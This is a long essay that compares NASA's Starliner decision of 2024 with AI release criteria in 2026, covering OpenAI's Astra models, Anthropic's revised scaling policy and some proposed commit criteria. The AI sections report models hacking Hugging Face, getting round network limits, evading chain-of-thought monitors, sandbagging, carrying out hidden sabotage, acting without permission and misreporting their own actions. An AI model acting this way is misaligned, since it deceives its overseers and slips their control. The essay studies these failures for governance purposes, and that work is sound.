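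Heat was the likely cause of the thruster problems. The thrusters' housings, called "doghouses", had become much hotter than engineers expected, perhaps because of sunlight combined with the way the thrusters fired. Heat could also vaporise propellant before it reached the thruster, which would reduce thrust. Nobody could tell how much each effect had contributed.

In late July, engineers fired Starliner's thrusters while it was docked. All but the one that had never recovered performed close to normally. Another, which had dropped to 80 percent of its rated thrust, was back at 98 percent, according to The Space Review's *Starliner's uncertain future*.

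Boeing announced on 2 August that it was confident Starliner could bring the crew home, and cited these tests along with about 100,000 computer simulations. (Its first version of the statement had given the number as a million.) But each piece of evidence also left room for doubt:

| Evidence | Grounds for confidence | Grounds for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Firings in orbit | The thrusters had recovered | Nobody knew how much use on the way home would weaken them again |
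| Ground tests | Engineers had reproduced the loss of thrust and found a likely cause | Temperatures and the number of firings differed from those in flight |
| Simulations | Boeing had tried a very large number of cases | More runs cannot reveal a failure that the model leaves out |

The return would depend on these thrusters during the *deorbit burn*, which slows a spacecraft so that it falls back into the atmosphere. Larger engines do the braking while the small thrusters keep the spacecraft pointing the right way. NASA's engineers worried about losing several thrusters to heat while helium was also leaking. Thrusters in one doghouse heat up together, so they can fail together, like the temperature sensors on STS-51-F.

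Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations and a former astronaut, said Boeing's engineers knew and trusted their hardware, while others "worried that we don't know for sure, so they estimate the risk higher". The two sides agreed on most of the measurements but disagreed about whether not understanding a failure should count as a risk in itself.

Steve Stich, who managed NASA's Commercial Crew Program, said the thruster's manufacturer, Aerojet Rocketdyne, had never seen it behave this way before. Boeing also had a financial reason to be optimistic. It had lost $1.6 billion on Starliner under a fixed-price contract, and returning without the crew could have made it harder to get NASA's approval for regular flights. Boeing's engineers could still have been right, but its financial interest is a reason not to let the supplier decide when the evidence is sufficient.

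### The poll on 24 August

NASA made the decision at an agency-level Flight Readiness Review, which Bowersox chaired. He told reporters that participants hear the mission's status, go through special topics and then answer a poll (quoted in Time). NASA (2024) had announced beforehand that anyone with a formal dissent would present it there, and that the review would have to reconcile it.

According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024), Bowersox polled these NASA organisations and officials:

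- the Commercial Crew Program, the space station programme and the headquarters division responsible for the station
- the Flight Operations Directorate, which includes the astronauts and flight directors
- the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which does independent technical reviews
- the technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, who can object without going through the programme's managers
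- the directors of the Johnson, Kennedy, Marshall and Stennis centres

All the organisations polled favoured bringing Starliner back empty. Boeing took part in the review, but Bowersox did not name it among those polled. Boeing's programme manager, Mark Nappi, told his staff afterwards that this was not the decision they had hoped for.

Wayne Hale, the former Shuttle manager who had forwarded the first request for photographs of Columbia, was "a little surprised" that nobody dissented. A poll can be unanimous because people have stopped objecting, as they had by the end of the Challenger teleconference. That is less likely here because the Commercial Crew Program, which had more reason than anyone else at NASA to want Starliner to succeed, voted against putting the crew on board.

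The managers had also asked for objections without requiring engineers to prove that anything was dangerous. Ten days before the poll, reporters asked about rumours of formal dissents. Officials explained that there was no decision yet to dissent from, and Russ DeLoach, NASA's safety chief, said he had been concentrating on "combating organizational silence". The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that he had asked people whether they had all the data they needed to make a good decision, and most said no. Boisjoly could have answered that question in 1986, but he was instead expected to prove that cold O-rings would fail.

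Bowersox said he had thought until a week before the review that the answers might come in time. Engineers were still evaluating a new model meant to predict how the thrusters would perform during the return, but it did not give NASA enough confidence. Jim Free, the associate administrator, said engineers still did not fully understand the physics. Bowersox said they did not know how much they could use the thrusters before running into trouble, but neither official said Starliner would probably fail.

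Because the crew could return on Crew Dragon instead, NASA only had to conclude that Starliner was appreciably riskier and that avoiding the extra risk justified a much longer stay in orbit. If Starliner had been the only vehicle available, NASA might have brought the crew home on it despite the same doubts about its thrusters.

### What the second spacecraft made possible

NASA had made general preparations for this situation. It had paid for two kinds of spacecraft, and both astronauts had trained for a full stay on the station, including spacewalks. But a second spacecraft could bring them home only if it had empty seats and somewhere to dock, and NASA had to arrange both during the summer.

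The next Crew Dragon flight, Crew-9, was due to launch on 18 August with four people. On 6 August, NASA postponed it to 24 September at the earliest. The next day, NASA described a fallback plan in which Starliner would return empty, Crew-9 would launch with only two people, and Wilmore and Williams would take the other two seats home in February 2025. Stich said NASA needed to decide by about mid-August to leave time for training.

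Astronomy's *NASA announces Boeing Starliner will return to Earth without crew* explained that Starliner also had to leave before Crew-9 could arrive, because the station had few suitable docking ports. Every week spent waiting for better thruster data therefore delayed Crew-9 and its spacecraft.

After the decision, NASA took Zena Cardman and Stephanie Wilson off Crew-9 less than a month before launch. Nick Hague and the cosmonaut Aleksandr Gorbunov flew without them. Engineers developed a simpler undocking procedure that moved Starliner away from the station quickly, and participants in a second review on 29 August polled "go" for an uncrewed departure, according to NASA (2024).

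They also switched off the software that shut down malfunctioning thrusters, because a weak thruster might still be more useful than none. Howard had similarly asked the crew of STS-51-F to switch off the engine limits. The Starliner engineers had time to make this decision before the capsule left.

NASA had not settled who should lead the decision. Under its procedures, declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" would have clarified who had authority and how to decide on the crew's return. NASA had designated the uncrewed 2019 flight a high-visibility close call, but it made no such declaration in 2024. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that a declaration soon after docking would have "dramatically improved" communication.

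### What the safe landing proved

Starliner undocked on the evening of 6 September and landed at White Sands about six hours later. Two service module thrusters ran hotter than expected during the deorbit burn but kept working. One of the 12 thrusters on the crew capsule failed, and a navigation computer was slow to pick up satellite signals after re-entry. None of these problems would have kept Wilmore and Williams from getting home.

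It is tempting to conclude that NASA kept them in space for nothing. But one safe landing is even weaker evidence than the 24 successful launches that Mulloy had cited before the Challenger accident. Suppose, only for illustration, that there were two equally plausible possibilities before the landing: either the return had a 1 in 20 chance of killing a crew, or it had a 1 in 1,000 chance. After one safe landing, the probability that the more dangerous possibility was true would be:

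0.95 / (0.95 + 0.999) ≈ 0.49

The landing would therefore have lowered it only from 50 percent to 49.

The failed capsule thruster mattered more than NASA first indicated. Stich said after the landing that a backup had prevented any loss of performance. This was true, but investigators later found that the backup was the last one for that direction of control, and that losing it would have killed any crew aboard.

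The thruster failure on the capsule does not prove that NASA was right either. NASA's reviewers had based their decision on the service module's thrusters, which had a different design and used a different kind of propellant system. The leading theory for the capsule failure was corrosion, not heat, so the reviewers can't be credited with foreseeing it. The failure does show that Starliner had weaknesses beyond the ones they had argued about.

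The evidence available in August 2024 is a better basis for judging the decision. NASA had an unexplained loss of thrust, a test that had raised new questions, and a proven alternative. Later work has supported its doubts. In February 2026, after another 18 months of analysis, engineers had probable causes for the service module failures, but NASA was still looking for the technical root cause. A few more weeks of study in 2024 would probably not have settled the cause.

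On the night of the landing, Stich defended the decision, although he admitted that it was hard to watch a successful return without the crew. He cited the lack of confidence in the thrusters, which the landing had not changed.

### The investigation and the mishap

NASA set up an independent team in February 2025 to investigate the flight. The team finished its report that November, and NASA published it on 19 February 2026 with many technical details blacked out. Isaacman, who had flown twice on the competing Crew Dragon before he joined NASA, presented the report in harsh terms, but the team had completed it before he took office.

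The investigators named three root causes. NASA had taken a hands-off approach to the contract, so it knew too little about the spacecraft. Boeing's systems engineering had been inadequate, so thrusters operated outside the conditions Boeing had qualified them for. The Commercial Crew Program had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful providers.

They also interviewed 66 people, whose accounts were much less favourable than what officials had told the public in 2024. Some thought NASA was having to prove Starliner unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Some felt that managers from Boeing and the programme were lobbying for the capsule, and one compared arguing against them to "pushing a rock uphill". Technical teams did not get enough time to evaluate data. Managers published no agendas, so people attended every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the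 crew would return.

Several interviewees described shouting, but Stich had told reporters in September 2024 that the discussions were tense but not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting". Members of the safety panel, who had sat in on some of the programme's decision boards, also praised the willingness to listen. The accounts may describe different meetings. But several people raised the unprofessional behaviour without being asked, and they had less reason than a programme manager to make the summer's discussions sound orderly.

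These findings suggest that NASA's process worked less well than the August decision alone would indicate. The final review correctly treated uncertainty about the thrusters as a reason not to fly the crew home on Starliner. But for part of the summer, engineers had been under the impression that the opposite standard applied, and some people with doubts may have kept quiet. The formal review gave them a last chance to object, but that is useful only if people still have their doubts by then.

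NASA accepted the team's recommendation to classify the flight as a Type A mishap. The category includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia, but also any accident that costs at least $2 million or in which a spacecraft unexpectedly departs from controlled flight. Starliner's problems had cost about 100 times the $2 million threshold, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026), and the spacecraft had temporarily lost the ability to manoeuvre normally near the station. Isaacman stressed that he was not comparing the flight with the two Shuttle accidents. The investigators wanted the classification partly to put the flight in NASA's mishap records, where later programmes could learn from it.

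Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and did not publicly dispute its findings. The company said it had made "substantial progress" on the technical faults and had changed its culture in line with the report.

NASA still wants two spacecraft, but the investigation shows why that is difficult. The wish to keep Starliner as a second option encouraged managers to accept the risk of launching it. Once it was in orbit, NASA could refuse the risk of bringing the crew home in it because Crew Dragon was available. Schedule pressure had made managers more willing to launch. The date kept slipping a little at a time, so the programme spent 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch.

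Isaacman has said that Starliner will not carry another crew until engineers understand and correct the technical causes, Boeing fully qualifies the propulsion system, and NASA and Boeing carry out the appropriate recommendations. Starliner will first fly with only cargo, and that flight has slipped from April 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest.

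## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: release criteria in use

NASA set the requirements for Starliner, and Boeing had to convince the agency that the capsule met them. An AI developer usually writes the requirements itself, runs the tests and decides whether its model has passed. In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, made three decisions about such requirements that outsiders could partly follow. OpenAI released a model that it considered capable of serious cyberattacks, then shelved its planned successor. Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop work if its safeguards were not good enough.

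NASA's record suggests what to ask about each decision: whether the criterion was written before the result was known, whether compliance was measurable, who had a say, who could waive the criterion, and whether the company published any exceptions.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A *frontier safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their time. Most frameworks contain *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that require specific safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might decide not to release a model able to help a novice make a known biological weapon until it has strong protection against misuse.

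If a pressure reading violates a launch commit criterion during a countdown, the launch team can wait for the reading to return to range. But a model that has crossed a capability threshold normally stays across it, so its release depends on whether the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and had proposed the idea, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Tests that don't do this can understate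 the danger.

METR recorded which elements each policy contained. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored how much the twelve companies had committed themselves to, using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 51:

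| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified before. All of them scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many also wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as a pause, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. By contrast, engineers could tell from NASA's form for the nitrogen purge that a pressure of 65 inches of water in the supply duct meant no launch.

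The low scores call for some caution because Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may do more, or less, than it has written down. They also took their criteria from an earlier proposal led by one of them, Siméon Campos, which drew on aviation, nuclear power and other industries with decades of practice. A score of 18 percent therefore partly measures the distance from their ideal. The figure of 51 percent is harder to dismiss, because each commitment behind it had already been made by at least one developer.

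### OpenAI's rule for a Critical model

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each capability has two thresholds. A model at the *High* level needs adequate safeguards before release. One at the *Critical* level also needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

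- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against well-defended targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI's rule for such a model was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard, which it had not yet written. The framework's appendix gave examples of safeguards only for the High level, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called even the High standard "super vague" because it did not make clear how much assurance would be enough.

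The framework is more precise about who decides. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the "go/no-go" decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

This looks like NASA's series of reviews, but the advisory group is weaker than NASA's technical authorities, who can object without going through a programme's managers. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms, choose its chair, and can decide without it. A NASA waiver identifies the requirement being set aside, but OpenAI's framework has no general waiver procedure and little need for one, because the chief executive can accept whatever risk remains.

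### "Cannot rule out"

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. A few weeks later, early tests of a different model, Astra, suggested that it might be Critical. OpenAI announced its response in stages:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision or announcement |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical, and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security requirements |
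| 18 August | It has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts that run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), appeared the day after the company reached its conclusion. OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that Astra was dangerous. NASA's lightning rules treat a cloud that nobody can measure in the same way.

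It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule, because it did not halt all development of Astra. According to OpenAI's 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), training and tests that met the new security requirements could continue, while a "significant number" of others stayed paused. The paused runs used *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

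OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The rule required a halt only until the company had specified the necessary controls, and on 7 August it listed several, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and constant monitoring. OpenAI also did not formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, so it could argue that the rule did not apply before then. But this means the company could influence when the rule took effect by choosing when to make the rating.

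The defence is also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI was still working out its requirements after 7 August. In its 18 August post, it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" them over the previous weeks. It was also still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It mentioned no new version when it announced the rating or in its release-day safety summary. OpenAI had therefore written the threshold 16 months before it needed it, but defined the safeguards for it while work on the model continued.

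NASA also left the response blank on its form for the nitrogen purge, but in that case the general procedure for stopping the clock applied, and nobody had to decide which parts of the countdown could continue.

### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected some answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

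Experts then tried Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer itself when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI could have cited the word "many" to argue that Astra was only High. To its credit, it chose the more cautious reading. But a company under more commercial pressure could reach the opposite conclusion from the same results without breaking the written rule.

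### Safeguards without a published pass mark

After OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the release depended on whether the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI considered both the harm an attacker could cause using the model and the harm the model could cause through actions nobody had authorised.

OpenAI guarded against attackers by training Astra to refuse dangerous requests and adding separate programs to detect misuse. It also released Astra to the public but at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Similarly, Apollo controllers could respond to a no-go by switching to a less ambitious mission instead of ending the flight.

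In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 59 percent. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be:

1 - 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

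Real attempts are not independent, and the other safeguards would stop some of them. But the calculation shows that refusals alone could not justify the release, and OpenAI did not claim they could.

The framework requires OpenAI to set a minimum standard of effectiveness for each safeguard. *Path to Astra* gives the results without those standards, so a reader cannot tell whether the 91.5 percent result passed easily or whether 85 percent would have stopped the release. NASA's change to the hydrogen limit raised a similar problem, but outsiders at least knew the limit was 16 percent.

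The evidence on unauthorised actions is mixed. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulation and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends partly on the number of tests. A model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 100 tests without a failure.

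The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a problem that OpenAI's simulation had not found. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised *supply-chain attacks* in simulation. These attacks reach a target through software the target gets from someone else.

Both results can be right. The tests were different, and Astra may have carried out more attacks partly because it was better at them. But the institute's finding makes it harder to accept OpenAI's general claim that Astra was its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended.

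### An instrument that became less reliable

OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Other programs check this text for signs that the model is about to do something unauthorised.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, disclosed that this method worked less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

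OpenAI stressed that Astra had done this mainly when instructed to, and that it was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions overall. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding. But the monitors were one of the safeguards that justified the release, and they had become less reliable for the model that most needed monitoring. A launch team with a doubtful pressure gauge would normally have to find another way to measure the pressure. OpenAI had other safeguards and had tested Astra's behaviour directly, but it did not state a minimum level of monitoring performance for release.

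Six days after the release, OpenAI added two clarifications to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its detailed safety report on the model. It wrote that finding no failures in its tests did not show that Astra would behave reliably elsewhere, and that readers should consider signs that the model could recognise a test. It also rewrote a section on how often Astra reasoned about being graded or monitored. These changes were useful, but they would have been more useful before the decision to launch.

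### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was meant to do longer and more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the release because the model had not met its standards for safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done. In tests, it sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, or gave a false account of its actions. Jain said OpenAI had been trying to make its models less likely to give up on difficult work. A model that persists longer can also be more likely to ignore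 a limit that prevents it from finishing a task.

This was a real no-go, because OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for the following month. It announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference. It kept the underlying model for later versions and planned to look for the cause of the behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

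The criterion the model failed is much less clear. OpenAI had written in August, before the decision, that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour. But that requirement was general, and Jain gave no score or limit in the remarks these outlets quoted. None of the three reports says who made the decision, whether anyone disagreed, or whether the advisory group made a recommendation. Under the framework, the chief executive could have released the model anyway.

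One possible explanation is that OpenAI compared each model with the one before it. It released GPT-6 Astra, which had stayed within its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor. This comparison is easy to make and prevents sudden declines, but it also lets a company keep accepting any fault the previous model had, much as NASA's engineers accepted eroded O-rings because earlier flights had survived them. OpenAI also did not apply the comparison to everything, since it released GPT-6 Astra even though the model was harder to monitor.

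The timing also makes the decision hard to interpret. By late September, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had targeted the websites of two US government agencies, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have held back GPT-6.1 Astra without this pressure.

### A time limit for stopping a training run

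OpenAI's closest equivalent to a flight rule applies to training rather than release. Under the procedure in its 18 August post, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

This rule has a trigger, a time limit, named teams and a default action. It also rightly requires the teams to show that continuing is safe.

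On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, OpenAI missed its limit by about two hours. Mint does not report what severity the system assigned to the alert, or when the teams first saw it.

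OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which reports on a policy statement that OpenAI published on 18 November. That statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

According to IT之家, OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. This would help if the delay in September was technical. If the teams spent most of that time deciding whether to act, stopping the model faster would have saved little time, and OpenAI would do better to rehearse the decision, as Kraft's controllers did before each launch.

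### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

In 2026, OpenAI kept its written rule on halting development but interpreted it generously, while Anthropic changed its rule. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks below acceptable levels.

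Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic (2026) said it had learned from more than two years of using the policy and wanted to keep the parts that had worked, improve others, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The condition about competitors suggests a more specific concern that if Anthropic stopped while a less careful company continued, the dangerous model would still arrive and Anthropic would lose much of its influence over how the industry develops. The company had also always reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the old pledge was less firm than many people assumed.

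The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomed the roadmap and the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Stelling and colleagues had raised a related objection in 2025, that if companies measure acceptable risk against their competitors, they can all lower their standards together without any appearing to fall behind.

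On balance, GovAI still thought it better for a company to be honest about the constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. The O-ring launch constraint that Mulloy kept waiving supports this argument, because it was on record as a protection but stopped no launches. If Anthropic's managers already knew they would not pause alone, the old pledge would have misled anyone who relied on it.

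But a pledge can be useful even if a company might break it. Under version 2.2, managers who wanted to continue without adequate safeguards would have had to break or rewrite a public promise, and either would have drawn attention to the danger. The competitor condition lets them continue while complying with the policy.

NASA's lightning rules also contain exceptions, but those depend on evidence that the danger has passed. Anthropic's exception can apply while the danger is unchanged, because it depends on how far a rival has got. That condition is also hard to assess, since Anthropic has to judge what counts as a significant lead and may not know what its rivals are developing.

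OpenAI's framework has a comparable exception with more conditions. If another developer releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic handled publication well by announcing the change and publishing the new text, whereas the O-ring waivers never reached NASA's top managers. No outside body had to approve the change, because the policy is voluntary. The timing is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot see what Anthropic knew in February about the models it was developing. A new policy is easier to trust if the people writing it do not yet know which models it will allow.

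Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. NASA amended the Shuttle's launch criteria for every mission, so frequent revision is not in itself a fault. But anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its policy must first find out which version was in force.

Anthropic's argument about competitors applies to every developer that sets its own limits, and OpenAI later made a similar point. On 30 November, it called on the leading developers to agree on common capability thresholds and to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). This was partly to keep careful companies from losing business to less careful ones. For the first threshold, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to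 show that they can monitor their models well enough, the area in which GPT-6 Astra had been worse than its predecessor.

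## Drafting commit criteria for a frontier AI launch

Unlike a rocket, an AI model has no single moment of launch. A developer trains the model, lets its employees use it and then sells access to it. Some developers also publish the *weights*, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run a copy. Each of these steps could count as a launch, because harm can begin at any of them. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests.

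| Step | What the developer can undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | It can stop the run and delete the model | Anything the model did outside its test environment |
| Internal use | It can withdraw employees' access | Harm from work that already relied on the model |
| Public access through the developer's servers | It can restrict or withdraw access | Answers customers already have and actions the model has taken |
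| Release of the weights | It can stop offering the download | Copies that other people hold |

Both internal use and public access have been reversed recently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how some employees tried a model built for long tasks, and the company paused their access after seeing failures that its tests had missed. The company restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring. According to Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. The government later lifted the restrictions.

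*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists access through a developer's servers and publication of the weights as two kinds of deployment, but launch criteria should treat them very differently. Flight controllers in Houston could still tell a crew to turn back after liftoff, whereas a developer has no control over a copy of the model on someone else's computer. The strictest criteria should therefore apply before the weights are released.

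The steps before public release need criteria too, because a model may already be acting on the laboratory's computers, whereas a rocket still on the pad is usually safe. Apollo controllers needed a "go" before each new phase. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November 2026, with one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company's narrower *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers models released outside the company, but covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight.

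### Five illustrative criteria

The entries below illustrate commit criteria for a hypothetical company that plans to offer a new model to the public through its own servers. They have the same fields as a NASA criterion, but no developer uses them.

| Criterion | Quantity | Limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Serious actions nobody authorised, such as attacking a computer outside the task | At most 1 in 4,750 tasks | Independent, realistic tasks that outside evaluators choose and the developer has never seen |
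| Resistance to misuse | Usable answers to forbidden requests about biological weapons | None in 2,000 hours of attempts | Skilled testers try any method they like against the model and all its safeguards |
| Monitoring | Planted sabotage attempts that the monitors miss | At most 8 in 300 | Testers instruct the model to evade the monitors |
| Stopping the model | Time from the order to the last output on any server | 60 seconds | Three unannounced drills in the week before release |
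| Outside testing | Working days that outside evaluators have had with the final version | At least 20 | The evaluators confirm the access log |

| Criterion | Period in force | Response if the model fails | Who may waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | From the final version until release | Hold; repeat with new tasks after any retraining | Nobody |
| Resistance to misuse | From the final version until release | Hold, or release without the affected ability | The board's safety committee, which must publish its reason before release |
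| Monitoring | From the start of internal use until the company retires the model | Stop all work that no person is watching | Nobody |
| Stopping the model | From the start of internal use until the company retires the model | Hold until three drills in a row succeed | Nobody |
| Outside testing | From delivery of the final version until release | Hold | The evaluators, only for an urgent repair to a model already in use |

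NASA's engineers gave more space on their form to reasons than to limits, and these limits need reasons too. Monitors that miss 5 percent of sabotage attempts would have only about a 3 percent chance of missing 8 or fewer in 300, so a pass is good evidence that a model's monitors catch at least 95 percent. As with the Shuttle's nitrogen purge, a failure here also removes a warning, because a low count of unauthorised actions may then only mean that they went undetected.

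The 60-second limit is a rough choice, looser than OpenAI's 35 seconds for research models because a public service runs on more machines. The drills matter more than the number because they also test whether anyone on duty is willing to give the order. A company can automate that decision for some failures. OpenAI's monitoring automatically stops a training job if it detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

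The EU's code of practice for AI developers recommends at least 20 business days for outside testing, according to *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay also titled "Moonshot Safety". The essay proposes 60 days.

The limit on misuse is the weakest of the five. After release, 1,000 people trying for two hours each would match the 2,000 hours of testing in an evening. So although the test can reveal that a model isn't ready, passing it doesn't show that the safeguards will last a week.

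### How many tests a limit needs

The limit of 1 in 4,750 comes from a calculation. Suppose that a model takes a serious unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and that the tasks are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* tasks without doing so is 0.999ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, this chance must be no more than 5 percent:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

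If the testers see one failure, they need more trials for the same confidence, because a bad model now has two ways to pass:

0.999ⁿ + n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 4,700

It may seem stricter to allow no failures at all, but that rule also stops more good models. Compare how the two rules treat a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks and one that is ten times better:

| Rule | Chance that a model failing 1 task in 1,000 passes | Chance that a model failing 1 task in 10,000 gets stopped |
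|---|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 tasks | 5% | 26% |
| At most one failure in 4,750 tasks | 5% | 8% |

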